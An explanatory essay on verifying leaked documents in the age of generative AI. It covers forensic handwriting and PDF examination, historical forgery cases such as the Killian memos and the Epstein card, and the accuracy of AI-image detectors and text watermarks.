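The AllocNet-T report contained careless mistakes that the next forger could avoid. Medieval clerks learned the correct form of a document from *formularia*, collections of model letters and contracts. A language model given ten genuine memos can help a forger in a similar way, reproducing within minutes the headings, the team names and even the way a particular manager opens a paragraph. The forger could also ask it to remove the excess that spoiled the AllocNet-T report, leaving a dull two-page note about one decision.

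Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of a company's genuine memos follow its usual template. A forger who has never seen one gets the template right 10% of the time, and a forger with real samples gets it right 85% of the time. Genuine memos then match the template nine times as often as the first forger's memos, but only about 1.06 times as often as the second's. A mismatch also becomes less informative, because it is nine times as common in the first forger's memos as in genuine ones, but only one and a half times as common in the second's. A document's form can still expose a poor fake, but a match is weak evidence of authenticity when the forger may have had samples.

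The archival bond is harder to copy. Anyone can type a ticket number into a memo, but putting a matching ticket into the company's tracking system, with the right date and comments from several employees, requires access to that system. Placing a draft among an outside reviewer's archived emails from last spring is harder still. Each additional record held by someone else is one more that the forger must alter or happen to match.

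These links have limits too. A dishonest employee may know real ticket numbers and meeting dates and can build a false memo around them, so confirming that a ticket exists shows only that the sender had inside knowledge. The recipient also needs to know whether the ticket concerns the same decision and, ideally, whether it refers to the memo. The company may control most of the related records and could withhold them or say that they do not exist. And if a forgery enters the files and employees believe it and reply to it, their replies become links that make it look real.

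Genuine documents often break the rules. Duranti acknowledged in 1989 that modern organisations follow documentary forms less strictly than old bureaucracies did, which makes their documents harder to analyse. Managers reuse old templates, mistype dates and send orders to the wrong list. An urgent decision may go out in a two-line email because nobody had time for a proper memo. A recipient with only three memos for comparison can hardly tell whether an irregularity is rare in that office's real records, so it is better to look for an explanation first, as Ficker did with his misdated charters.

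Diplomatic analysis is of limited use for chat messages. Duranti warns that it may reveal little about personal documents, because people writing privately need not follow any rules. Workplace chat often resembles private writing more than official correspondence, so its tone and spelling prove very little. The useful features of a chat screenshot are the names, the times and the surrounding messages.

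### Whether archivists need new concepts

Archivists disagree about how much generative AI changes the concepts they work with. Yeo (2024) argued in *Artificial intelligence and the future(s) of archival theory and practice* that it changes their practice much more than their concepts. Yeo noted that deepfakes are forgeries in the traditional language of archivists, since they purport to be something they are not. Archivists may need new tools to find them, but deepfakes raise the same questions about authenticity and reliability as older methods of falsification.

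The concept of an author is harder to apply. In *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025), a presentation about the current phase of InterPARES, Duranti still held that an AI system is not an author under existing frameworks. But she acknowledged that archivists, who have traditionally treated computers as tools, will find this harder as systems act more autonomously and people understand them less. If the law recognised AI systems as agents, record keepers would have to adjust. Her project recommends keeping *paradata*, information about the tools and procedures that produced a record and the people who used them. Examples include the model version, its logs and the organisation's AI policy.

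The Blinken OSA Archives held two discussions in October 2025 on whether archives should preserve documents that nobody can connect to a person, according to *Synthetic documents in the archives of the future* (2026), a report from the Hungarian research group KDK. The participants were archivists, social scientists and computing specialists. Keeping such documents could distort later understanding of the past, particularly if people or machines use them as sources for further documents. A special issue of the journal *Információs Társadalom* followed the discussions.

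American institutions have taken a more technical approach. In their white paper *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) called on libraries, archives and museums to act. In a passage quoted by beSpacific, they describe authenticity and provenance as long-standing archival principles, but say that AI increasingly affects the processes built on them. The paper came from a group interested in attaching verifiable histories to digital files. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025), an earlier account of the work, lists as an open question how these histories could protect the authenticity of redacted records.

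For a leaked memo, Yeo's position is more convincing. The recipient wants to know whether a particular manager issued it, and that question is the same whether the suspected forger used a pen or a chatbot. The difficulty Duranti describes arises when a company's systems make records without anyone's attention. Yeo notes that software now writes the minutes of online meetings and that human checking is optional. Minutes that nobody has read can still be an authentic company record, but no person has vouched for their contents. If such minutes agree with a memo, the recipient should not treat them as independent confirmation. The software may have recorded the discussion incorrectly, or summarised the memo itself if someone shared it during the call.

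### The invented memo

In the invented case, the recipient finds three older memos from the same AI company in the public file of an unrelated lawsuit. The new memo has the same heading, date format and style of team name, and like the others it has no signature. A conference programme from that month shows that the manager named as its author held the right post. The memo concerns one decision. In flat wording, the manager asks two colleagues to take a test out of the public report before publication, and does not call this concealment. The recipient gives the match in form little weight because a forger could have found the same three memos and the same programme.

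The references in the memo are more promising. It mentions a meeting two days earlier and gives a ticket number from the company's task-tracking system. If the memo is authentic, the meeting probably had a calendar invitation, and several people should remember attending. The ticket should have a title, an owner and a history of changes. The public report should also have an earlier draft that still included the test. The recipient writes down these expectations and who might hold each record.

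The recipient can partly check the ticket number even without access to the system, because many tracking systems number tickets consecutively. Engineers sometimes leave dated ticket numbers in code that their company publishes. From several of these, the recipient can estimate which numbers the company was using when the manager supposedly wrote the memo. Suppose the system had issued 60,000 numbers, about 700 of them in that month. A forger who picked one of the 60,000 at random would choose one from the right month only about 1% of the time, although a forger who had seen a real ticket from the period could easily choose a plausible number.

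The recipient also asks the sender what the ticket was called and who opened it, but tells the sender not to look it up, because the system may log the search. The sender remembers the title and that the ticket mentioned a draft already with an outside reviewer. If that draft exists, it is beyond the sender's control and probably the company's too.

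## Examining the file, the page and the handwriting

An examiner can start on the memo while the recipient looks for the meeting, the ticket and the reviewer's draft. Forensic document examiners study handwriting, ink, paper, print and computer files to find out how someone made a document and whether anyone altered it. They developed most of their tests for paper, but most leaks now arrive as files.

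### What a scan loses

An examiner with an original page can use a magnifier to look for signs of how it was produced. Laser toner sits on top of the paper's fibres, inkjet ink soaks into them, and a typewriter leaves dents. A lamp shining from the side shows grooves left by someone writing on the sheet above. For fainter grooves, examiners use an electrostatic detection apparatus. They stretch a plastic film over the page, charge the film and pour toner across it, and the toner collects where the pen pressed. Infrared light can distinguish two black inks that look identical, which may reveal a word or figure added later.

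The FBI's *Laboratory Report* (2020), on a card supposedly sent by the financier Jeffrey Epstein, shows how much physical detail an original can hold. The examiner recovered indented writing from three pages submitted for comparison and found that two torn sheets had once been attached. The report also notes that the postage stamp's edges could later be compared with known stamps. The laboratory had electronic images of the card and its envelope but did not examine them because it had the originals.

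Most of these tests are impossible on a scan:

| Feature | On the original page | On a scan or PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Shape, proportions, pen pressure and signs of tracing | Shape and proportions, with little evidence of pressure |
| Ink | Type of ink, and sometimes later additions | Colour only |
| Indentations | Visible with side lighting or electrostatic tests | Almost always lost |
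| Printing process | Visible under magnification | Usually lost, though tracking dots may survive in a sharp colour scan |
| Typeface and spacing | Measurable | Measurable if the copy is sharp and undistorted |
| Paper, stamps and torn edges | Open to comparison with known samples | Outline only |

A scan can also hide signs that a document was pasted together. Someone can cut a real signature out of one letter, lay it on another and copy the result, leaving no edge or change of ink to find. Even in a scan, a signature that fits perfectly over another is probably a copy of it, because nobody signs in exactly the same way twice.

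### How often handwriting examiners are right

Handwriting examiners look at features such as line quality, spacing, size and proportions. They study the disputed writing and the known writing separately, compare them, and then judge how significant the similarities and differences are. A second examiner should check the conclusion. The method is general enough that *Forensic document examination and algorithmic handwriting analysis of Judahite biblical period inscriptions* applies it to ancient Hebrew writing on pieces of pottery. Comparison is difficult because one person's writing varies with mood, health, pen and surface, so the examiner needs enough known writing to see how much it normally varies.

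Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, ran the largest test so far of how well this works. They recruited 86 practising examiners and assigned each of them 100 comparisons over about ten months. In 44 of the 100, the same person had written both samples. The examiners worked from digital images, mostly of about half a page of writing, so the results apply to scans. The researchers chose different writers whose hands looked alike to a layperson and left out the easy cases. Examiners gave one of five answers:

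| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer (2,863 answers) | Different writers (3,713 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by this person | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by this person | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by this person | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by this person | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Dividing one column by the other gives a rough likelihood ratio for each answer. "Written" was about 17 times as common when the writer was the same, and "probably written" about 7 times. "Not written" was about 27 times as common when the writers were different, and "probably not" about 23 times, so a cautious exclusion was almost as strong evidence as a firm one.

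Individual examiners' results differed widely from the averages. Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 firm false matches. Those with at least two years of supervised training, who had not testified as experts before finishing it, gave firm answers less often, but 95.2% of their "written" conclusions were correct, against 89.6% for the rest. Writing by twins produced firm false matches in 8.7% of comparisons, against 2.5% for other pairs of different writers. When examiners made firm false matches, they had usually rated the comparison as easy, so an examiner's confidence is not much protection. A second opinion may offer more, because when more than half of the examiners gave the same answer, it never contradicted the truth. But each comparison went to at least 31 people, and a recipient is unlikely to find even two.

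Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued from the study's own data that 3.1% understates the rate of false matches. Leaving "no conclusion" answers out of the total raises the rate to 3.6%. Kukucka also objected to counting only firm errors, since including wrong "probably written" answers raises the rate to about 9%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that examiners deliberately distinguish firm from qualified conclusions, and that the original study reported several ways of handling inconclusive ones. A recipient who would publish based on a "probably written" answer should use the higher figure, because those mistakes would reach the public too.

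Inconclusive answers make it harder to compare experts with amateurs. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes a test by Bird and colleagues in which professionals and novices had to tell genuine handwriting from disguised handwriting. The professionals were right 73% of the time, wrong 4% of the time and otherwise undecided. The novices were right more often (80%) but also wrong more often (12%). Knowing when to give no answer seems to be a large part of the professionals' skill. Crot and Marquis (2024), in *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination*, used fifteen indicators to compare studies of this kind, which suggests that a single error rate conveys little.

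None of these figures applies directly to a forged note. The study by Hicklin and colleagues, which the FBI funded according to Scientific American, included no signatures, and as far as the researchers knew, everyone wrote naturally. Examiners face a different task when a forger has practised someone's handwriting or had an image generator imitate it. An AI-generated picture of handwriting shows no real traces of pen pressure or ink, but neither does a low-quality scan of a real note. It is therefore sensible to ask for the original of a handwritten leak, or at least a sharp colour scan, before paying anyone to compare the handwriting.

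Comparison also needs writing whose author is certain. In May 2026 experts compared two disputed notes connected with Epstein's time in jail and thought one person might have written both, according to Witness Directory's *Handwriting Experts Analyse Newly Released Epstein Jail Note* (2026), which summarised an Associated Press report. Such a match links the notes but does not identify the writer. Known samples, like the memos used for comparison, should not come from the sender. The examiner should also hear as little as possible about the accusation, because knowing which answer the recipient hopes for can influence the result. A report from NIST, the American standards institute, discusses what background information handwriting examiners need for their task.

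### The card from Epstein to Nassar

On 23 December 2025 the US Justice Department released a handwritten card signed "J. Epstein" and addressed to Larry Nassar, the imprisoned former gymnastics doctor. For a few hours it seemed to be important evidence, because it referred to "our president", then Donald Trump. The department then announced that the FBI had confirmed the card was fake and that the handwriting "does not appear to match" Epstein's (Axios, *Epstein letter to Larry Nassar is fake, Justice Department says*, 2025). It also cited the postmark and the return address, according to the Detroit television station WXYZ. These grounds can be checked against the department's own files.

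Handwriting is the weakest ground. In its 2020 report, the FBI laboratory said it could not make a meaningful comparison because it had no verified writing by Epstein that was similar enough in style, wording and format. Agents had sent it papers from Epstein's cell, but nobody had established who wrote them. The laboratory suggested looking for business papers, letters or cancelled cheques instead. A CNN report carried by KRDO (2025) noted that the department did not specifically say its finding rested on the 2020 analysis. The FBI may have compared the writing later, but the 2020 report supports neither a match nor a mismatch.

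The postmark is better evidence. The FBI's *Request for Laboratory Examinations* records it as "NOVA 220" and 13 August 2019, three days after Epstein died in a Manhattan jail. The date alone proves little, since prison mail can wait days for processing. The location is harder to explain, because a delay would not account for a northern Virginia postmark on a letter from Manhattan. A visitor could have carried the card out and posted it in Virginia, or the postal service could have sent the jail's mail through an unusual sorting centre. Other envelopes posted from the jail that week would show whether the second explanation is plausible.

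The department overstated its case about the return address. It first said that the envelope named the wrong jail. The envelope said "Manhattan Correctional", with the postcode 10007. Epstein was in the Metropolitan Correctional Center, which is in Manhattan and has that postcode, and the card went back there when the prison in Arizona returned it. So the sender meant the right jail but got its name wrong. A prisoner who had been there for only five weeks might make that mistake, though an outsider seems more likely to. The missing inmate number is stronger evidence of forgery, because the department says outgoing mail must have one. Here too, other prisoners' envelopes would show whether staff enforced the rule.

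Both the Virginia postmark and the missing number suggest that the card never passed through the jail's outgoing mail. They are not fully independent, however, because a card that Epstein wrote and someone smuggled out could have both. Even so, somebody else most likely wrote it. That person did not need generative AI, since custody records show that the jail received the card in 2019, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Epstein files*. When officials announce that a document is fake, each of their reasons deserves the same check as a leaker's reasons for calling it real.

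### Type that is too new for its date

Typeface is one of the few features that survive both photocopying and scanning, and it has decided some well-known disputes. *What We Can Deduce from a Leaked PDF*, a post on a typography forum, treats the Killian memos as essential to any discussion of the subject. A 2004 *60 Minutes* segment on George W. Bush's service in the Air National Guard relied on these memos, which were dated 1972 and 1973 and bore the name of Jerry Killian, Bush's squadron commander, who had died in 1984.

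Within hours of the broadcast, online readers noticed that the characters in the memos had different widths, as in a printed book, and that a small raised "th" followed some numbers. Ordinary office typewriters of the period gave every character the same width. Defenders of the memos correctly replied that some machines of the early 1970s could produce variable spacing or a raised "th". Then a blogger typed one of the memos into Microsoft Word with its default settings, and the characters and line breaks fell in almost the same places. This match was much stronger evidence than any single feature, because a typist in 1973 would have had to reproduce by accident the default layout of a program that did not yet exist.

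CBS, which made the programme, had only copies of the memos. Its source said he had burned the papers he received after copying them. An examiner with an original could quickly have seen whether a typewriter had struck the paper or a printer had laid toner on it. One of the network's experts had vouched for a signature, but someone could have copied a real signature onto a false memo. A panel appointed by CBS severely criticised the reporting but did not rule definitively on whether the memos were forged. Killian's former secretary said she had not typed them but that they reflected his views. If she was right, the accusation may have been partly true, but the memos could no longer help to prove it.

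A font's release date became evidence in a Pakistani court case. In 2017 the Supreme Court was hearing claims that arose from the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. Maryam Nawaz, the prime minister's daughter, had submitted trust deeds for London flats that were dated February 2006 and typed in Calibri. Robert Radley, a British examiner working for the court's investigators, reported that Calibri had not been commercially available before 31 January 2007.

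The phrase "commercially available" mattered because Microsoft had included Calibri in trial versions of its software before the general release, as Radley accepted in cross-examination. Someone could therefore have typed a deed in Calibri in early 2006, though the font's designer thought it unlikely that anyone would have used an unknown font for official papers. After 2007 Calibri was the default font in Word, so someone typing the deeds later and backdating them would have used it without having to choose it. The font made backdating much more probable but did not prove it, and it could not show whether the family had made the same agreement in 2006 and retyped it afterwards. A court convicted Maryam Nawaz in 2018, and an appeal court acquitted her in 2022.

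A recipient today could face the same problem with Aptos, which replaced Calibri as Microsoft's default in 2023 but had been available under another name since 2021. Both older cases involved documents that were probably made well after the dates on them. The invented memo is only a few months old, and a forger who writes a recent memo on a current computer will get a plausible typeface without trying.

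### Taking a PDF apart

A PDF consists of numbered objects, such as blocks of text, fonts and pictures, with an index that lets a viewer find them. Free software can list them without an internet connection. The examiner can work through a copy of the file in this order:

1. Read the software fields. One usually names the program in which someone wrote the document, and another names the program that turned it into a PDF. The file also gives the version of the PDF format it follows. Software newer than the document's date needs an explanation, though a later export of an old memo is a common one.
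2. Compare the dates. Many PDFs store the times of creation and last change in two separate places, often with a time zone. If the two places disagree, someone may have edited one and forgotten the other. All the dates ultimately come from a computer's clock, which anyone can reset.
3. List the fonts. Most PDFs carry the characters they need, so the file identifies its typefaces even on a computer that lacks them. A single sentence in a different version of the same font may be a later insertion.
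4. Look for earlier versions. Some programs save a change by adding it to the end of the file and leaving the old contents in place. The examiner can remove the addition and see the page as it was. Many files also have a pair of identifiers, one fixed at creation and one that changes with each save, so a difference between them suggests that someone saved the file again.
5. Separate the pictures. A page that looks like one scan may consist of a scan with stamps, boxes or text on top.
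6. Compare everything with files that certainly came from the same system.

The blog emptywheel describes a case in which separating the images in a PDF revealed the order of changes to a page. In the prosecution of Michael Flynn, President Trump's first national security adviser, the Justice Department filed a PDF of handwritten notes by Andrew McCabe, a former deputy director of the FBI. Someone had added a date to the filed copy. A technical expert separated the objects in the PDF and recovered the scan underneath the department's page stamp and footer. The scan already had a redaction where the footer would go, so someone had covered that part of the page before the footer was added. Emptywheel's *Shorter DOJ* reports that the department told the court it had made no material alterations. The layers could not establish the reason for the changes, and the added date did not mean that the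 notes underneath were false.

Missing metadata is not suspicious in itself. Careful sources remove it, some messaging apps strip it from pictures, and printing and scanning a document creates a new file without the original data. A forger can use the same methods to hide mistakes. An examiner who has only a scan has little to study beyond the visible page.

### Why a consistent file proves little

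A forger who types a memo from scratch and exports it once automatically gets a file whose dates, fonts and software all agree. People often find this consistency reassuring, but genuine documents have usually passed through scanners, email systems and redaction tools, which each leave traces that can conflict. If 80% of genuine leaked PDFs and 90% of those forged from scratch were free of contradictions, finding none would count very slightly in favour of forgery. The check is still worth doing because it can catch someone who altered a real file carelessly.

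A match with an unusual export process is much better evidence. For example, a company's document system might use an old version of a little-known PDF program, make pages two millimetres too short, and put its own reference number in the title field. Nobody reading a memo would notice these details. If 70% of the company's memos have all three features and only one in 500 forged files would have them by chance, a match is 350 times as likely for a genuine memo as for a fake.

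As with a memo's template, that figure falls sharply if the forger has a genuine file to copy. Anyone can type new values into the software and date fields, and someone with a real PDF can change its text and keep most of its other features. A match is therefore the strongest evidence when few outsiders have seen the reference files.

### The leaked FBI notes

A file comparison can easily seem to prove more than it does, as a dispute from 2026 shows. In August, pages circulated online that were supposedly copies of FBI agents' handwritten notes from interviews in the Epstein investigation. The government had released typed reports of the interviews in March but withheld the notes. Rye (2026) examined three PDFs of the pages in *The Receipts* and argued that the notes were almost certainly genuine.

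All three leaked files had the same unusual features. OpenPDF 3.0.0 had produced them in version 2.0 of the PDF format, on American letter-size pages, and their titles looked like reference numbers from a legal document-management system. They were created within fourteen seconds of each other on 6 March 2026, the morning after the government released the typed reports, according to their creation times. Rye then took 35 files from across the twelve sets of documents on the Justice Department's website. Unlike the leaked files, all 35 used version 1.5, had no producer name, title or dates, and kept the original size of the scan.

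This mismatch is weak evidence of forgery. A department that strips metadata from files before publishing them will have internal copies that look different, so a genuine leak might well not match the published files. The shared features are also weak evidence of authenticity. They suggest that one person or system exported all three files in one sitting, which a forger could also have done. OpenPDF is free, and anyone can type a reference number into a title field. To identify the source, Rye would have needed other files known to come from the same internal system.

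Rye's case for authenticity therefore depended on the contents, which agreed closely with the typed reports. But a forger could have written the notes from those reports, which were public. If the creation times are right, a forger who relied on the published reports had less than a day, though the times are as easy to alter as any others. Details that nobody had published would make a better test. The Daily Beast reported that the *Post and Courier* newspaper had reviewed handwritten FBI notes and found details missing from the official summaries. If the leaked pages contained details that the newspaper had seen but not printed, the match would be much harder to explain as forgery, although both copies might have come from the same source.

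Better files for comparison were also available. *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes* (Jana, 2026) reports that a lawsuit had identified nearly 100 examples of handwritten interview notes among the documents the department had already released. Those examples could show how agents laid out their pages and, if any were by the same agents, what their handwriting looked like.

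The original notes could settle whether the leaked pages are authentic. ABC News' *Judge orders DOJ to turn over some unredacted Epstein files* (2026) reported that in June a federal judge ordered the department to hand over some withheld material or explain why it had not. The department later gave the judge the original notes, and on 9 November he ordered it to publish redacted copies within two weeks. It appealed on 17 November. On 22 November, Jana noted that nobody had established whether the leaked pages were authentic. Raw Story's *Blanche's 'telling' slip-up in filing leaves door open for Epstein files release* (2026) reported that by 25 November the government had also asked for a stay of the order. The leaked pages may well be real, but the file analysis is not a good reason to think so.

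### The memo and the screenshot

The invented memo has no signature and never existed on paper, so the examiner has only the file. The file's software fields list a common word processor and its built-in PDF export. Several reports on the company's website from the same quarter list the same program and version. The memo's headings use a typeface the company licenses for its publications, and the body text uses the same standard font as the reports. The examiner finds no earlier versions in the file and nothing pasted over the page.

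The PDF's creation time is four days after the memo's date. Before mentioning this gap, the recipient asks how the sender made the PDF. The sender says they exported it from a shared document later that week, which fits the creation time. But if the company's system logged the export, the time could identify the sender, so the recipient keeps it out of every message and draft.

A clear mismatch with the company's files would have needed explaining, but the match is weak evidence because millions of offices use the word processor and the reports are public. The recipient records it as slight support for the claim that the memo came from the company, and as no evidence about the failed test.

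The chat screenshot yields nothing useful. It has no location or camera data, but screenshots seldom do, and its dimensions fit many ordinary laptops. Anyone can use a web browser's built-in tools to change the words of a chat on their own screen and then take a screenshot. An examiner would find no altered pixels in such a forgery, because the forger changed the words before taking the screenshot.

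## What AI detectors and watermarks can show

The file examination gave slight support for the invented memo and none for the screenshot. The recipient may now want to try software that looks for signs of AI. A detector estimates from the words or pixels whether AI made something. A watermark checker looks for a hidden signal that an AI company put into its system's output. A watermark is much stronger evidence than a detector's estimate, though people often confuse the two.

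### How text detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it usually picks a likely one. The simplest text detectors use a model to calculate how probable each word in a document is, then flag writing that is unusually predictable. Other detectors are classifiers, programs trained on many human and AI passages to recognize the features that distinguish the two. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives examples of AI writing habits that classifiers can detect, including overuse of the word "quietly".

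AI detectors measure how closely a text resembles AI writing. Office memos are hard to classify this way because stock phrases can make a memo written by a person look as predictable as a chatbot's. A detector's accuracy on student essays or news articles is a poor guide to how often it would flag one company's memos. The recipient of the documents can roughly estimate that rate by running the detector on genuine memos from the same office, ideally some that predate chatbots.

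### How image detectors perform on documents

Image detectors look for traces that generators leave. According to *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), these include odd patterns in the fine detail, side effects of enlarging an image during generation, and small areas that don't match their surroundings. Some detectors have a generator rebuild the picture and measure what changes. Older tools for finding altered documents look for sharp breaks around a changed word, but AI editing can blend the change into the page.

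Fu and colleagues tested whether detectors work as well on documents as on ordinary photographs. They took 545 photographs of documents such as books, receipts and tickets, and 545 ordinary photographs, and had the same AI models remake both sets. They then set each detector to flag 5% of the genuine images by mistake:

| Detector | AI versions of ordinary photographs caught | AI versions of documents caught |
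|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% |
| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| DRCT | 14.4% | 19.0% |
| Effort | 2.9% | 5.3% |

The four better detectors all did worse on documents. One reason is that the traces are concentrated around the text, and blank areas contain few of them. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, so the result can depend on how much text is there.

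The researchers then built a larger collection with 27,000 AI-made images. Half the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2%. On documents OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 generated from scratch, eight of the nine scored between 47% and 52%. A detector the researchers trained on documents averaged 85.3%.

The detectors did worst on born-digital documents, which started as computer files rather than photographs of paper. Half of these documents were genuine, and AI had changed details such as amounts or dates in the other half. The detector with the best overall average scored 39.1% and 36.1% on the two sets. Even the detector trained on documents, which had learned from photographs of them, scored only 65.6% and 50.0%. DDA scored 23.9% on one set, which is possible only if it flagged more than half of the genuine documents. The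 invented memo and screenshot are both born-digital, so a recipient who trusted such a detector could easily reject real evidence.

Two other benchmarks found that detectors perform poorly on images of text. *TextFake* (2026) tested detectors on 20,000 such images in 28 languages. Their average accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 86.7% on a standard set of natural images. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on GPT-Image-2 output and found that results varied widely between image types, which included receipts, tables and screenshots.

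Newer detectors may do better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a detector that was 95.77% accurate on a set of GPT-Image-2 images in its developers' tests. It averaged 78.7 across a set of document-tampering benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for the best older tool. On altered receipts, however, the older tool scored 92.1 and the new one 81.7. A detector's average score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular kind of document.

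Compression can also make detectors less accurate. Fu and colleagues left out many older detectors because an earlier benchmark had found that their accuracy fell to nearly 50% on lightly compressed JPEG images. Messaging apps often compress pictures more heavily than that. Unfamiliar material can reduce accuracy as much. With one generator at one setting, MIRROR detected 90.3% of the remade photographs but only 55.4% of the remade documents.

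Identity documents may be harder to fake convincingly than memos. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) found that publicly available generators could copy the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. This finding is little help in checking a memo, which has no security features to examine.

### When the pixels contain nothing to find

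An AI agent can also alter a PDF without generating an image, by using an editing tool to replace only selected text. An image detector then has no generated pixels to find.

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with experience of checking loan documents would notice AI forgeries. AI agents changed the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine financial documents to make 134 forged PDFs for three fictitious loan applicants. Three experienced reviewers each checked one applicant's files, without knowing they were forged.

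The reviewers returned 132 judgements, of which 14 (10.6%) raised a concern about a real alteration. All 14 involved identifying numbers that disagreed, such as two different account numbers in one statement. The forgery process had introduced these mismatches, and the researchers knowingly left them in. Reviewers noticed the mismatch in 9 of 23 cases where numbers disagreed within a single file. They caught none of the 31 files without a mismatch. Some also thought shaded backgrounds looked edited, but the genuine statements had the same shading.

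The 10.6% is a rough figure because the study had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, and it came from a company that sells fraud detection. The method that worked for the reviewers is more useful. They compared details across the documents, and a recipient can do the same with names, dates and ticket numbers.

### How a watermark works

A language model often has several equally good words to choose from. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the choice is random, but a watermark makes it depend on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

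A watermark is easier to detect in longer text, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that the model draws two candidate words at each step, the key gives each a score of 0 or 1, and the model keeps the one with the higher score. In unmarked text, about half the words would score 1 by chance. The watermark raises that to three quarters wherever the two candidates differ, which might be at one word in three. In an 800-word memo, about 467 words would then score 1 instead of 400, and unmarked text would reach a count that high about once in a million tries. In a 40-word chat message, about 23 words would score 1 instead of 20, and unmarked text would reach that count about one time in five.

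Text with little freedom of wording is also hard to watermark, because the model can't vary names, figures or exact technical terms. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports concerns that repetitive material such as boilerplate code can match the watermark pattern by accident and cause false alarms.

Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector for its own text watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The drop to 17% can also affect honest documents, because a manager who revises a chatbot's draft might easily change a quarter of the words. Anthropic had published no error rates for its own watermark by mid-August, according to The Next Web (2026).

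SynthID adds a pattern to an image's pixels that is too faint to see. In *Good news on the AI slop front. No, really!*, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025) describe a test with ten lightly edited screenshots of images made with Google's Gemini. Gemini identified all ten as made with Google's AI. Ten images are too few to establish an error rate, but the result suggests that the mark can survive a screenshot.

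### Who adds watermarks, and who can check them

Since 2 August 2026, European Union rules have required AI providers to mark generated content so that machines can recognise it. The large companies' own pages confirm that they now do this, though each covers different material:

| Company | Images | Text | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID in Gemini | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
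| OpenAI | SynthID on supported images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer service | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and optional for developers elsewhere | Anyone, for images, audio and PDFs; researchers first, for text |
| Anthropic | A signed label in the file, with no watermark in the pixels | Current Claude models and many older ones, worldwide | Approved organisations for text; anyone for file labels |

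OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026) describes who gets the text watermarking that OpenAI announced in October. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI's public checker now accepts PDFs, but it finds a watermark only if OpenAI's tools processed the file and a supported signal remains.

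Google's public checker can also find watermarks from its partners OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. InfoQ reports that Meta also adds watermarks to images. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, media organisations and fact-checkers among those who can apply to use the detector for Claude's text. Each company's key works only for its own text, so a negative result from one company's detector doesn't show whether another company's model wrote the text.

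### What a positive or negative result means

A SynthID mark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool, or a partner's, processed an image, but it does not show that the tool invented the image's contents. If a source photographs a real memo and asks ChatGPT to straighten the page and remove a shadow, the result may carry OpenAI's watermark even though the memo is genuine. OpenAI warns that its checker does not identify who created the content or why, or confirm that it is accurate. An image model may also redraw letters or figures while cleaning up a page, so the recipient should ask for the original photograph before relying on any detail.

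The same problem affects text. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that communications staff could put an AI mark on human-drafted press releases just by using Claude to tidy, translate or format them. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the risk depends on how much of the text Claude writes. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a genuine memo it translates from German will carry the mark. If Claude corrects only a few commas, there may be too little new text for the mark to be detectable.

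Finding no watermark proves very little. The document may predate watermarking, come from another company's tool, or have lost its watermark through compression or conversion. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can also choose whether it adds a watermark. A memo forged without AI would have no AI watermark either.

### AI-written does not mean fabricated

Even a perfect AI detector could not show whether a memo was genuine, because a manager can issue a real memo drafted by a chatbot and a forger can write a fake one without AI. The forged memos that *60 Minutes* broadcast in 2004, for example, would have passed an AI detector because they were written before chatbots could produce such documents.

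An AI flag on a memo helps identify a forgery only if forgers use AI much more often than the company's own managers do. In an office where most people draft with chatbots, the flag does little to distinguish a forged memo from a real one. It is stronger evidence when AI use would be inconsistent with the memo's claimed origin, for example if a memo dated 2015 carries a watermark introduced in 2026. Even then, somebody may have used AI to translate or retype an older document, so the recipient should ask how the copy was made.

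Images are different because a genuine screenshot or scan does not normally come from an image generator. If an image carries an AI watermark, the sender needs to explain why. Sometimes an innocent explanation is hard to imagine, as with the Google watermark on the employee badge in the food-delivery hoax.

### The Homeland Security memo

On 17 November 2026, an image of a memo circulated on X. It appeared to be a notice to staff from the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency. According to the memo, Apple's iOS 27 update had switched on a "Live Listening" feature on their phones, which was now recording nearby conversations and sending transcripts to Apple for advertising.

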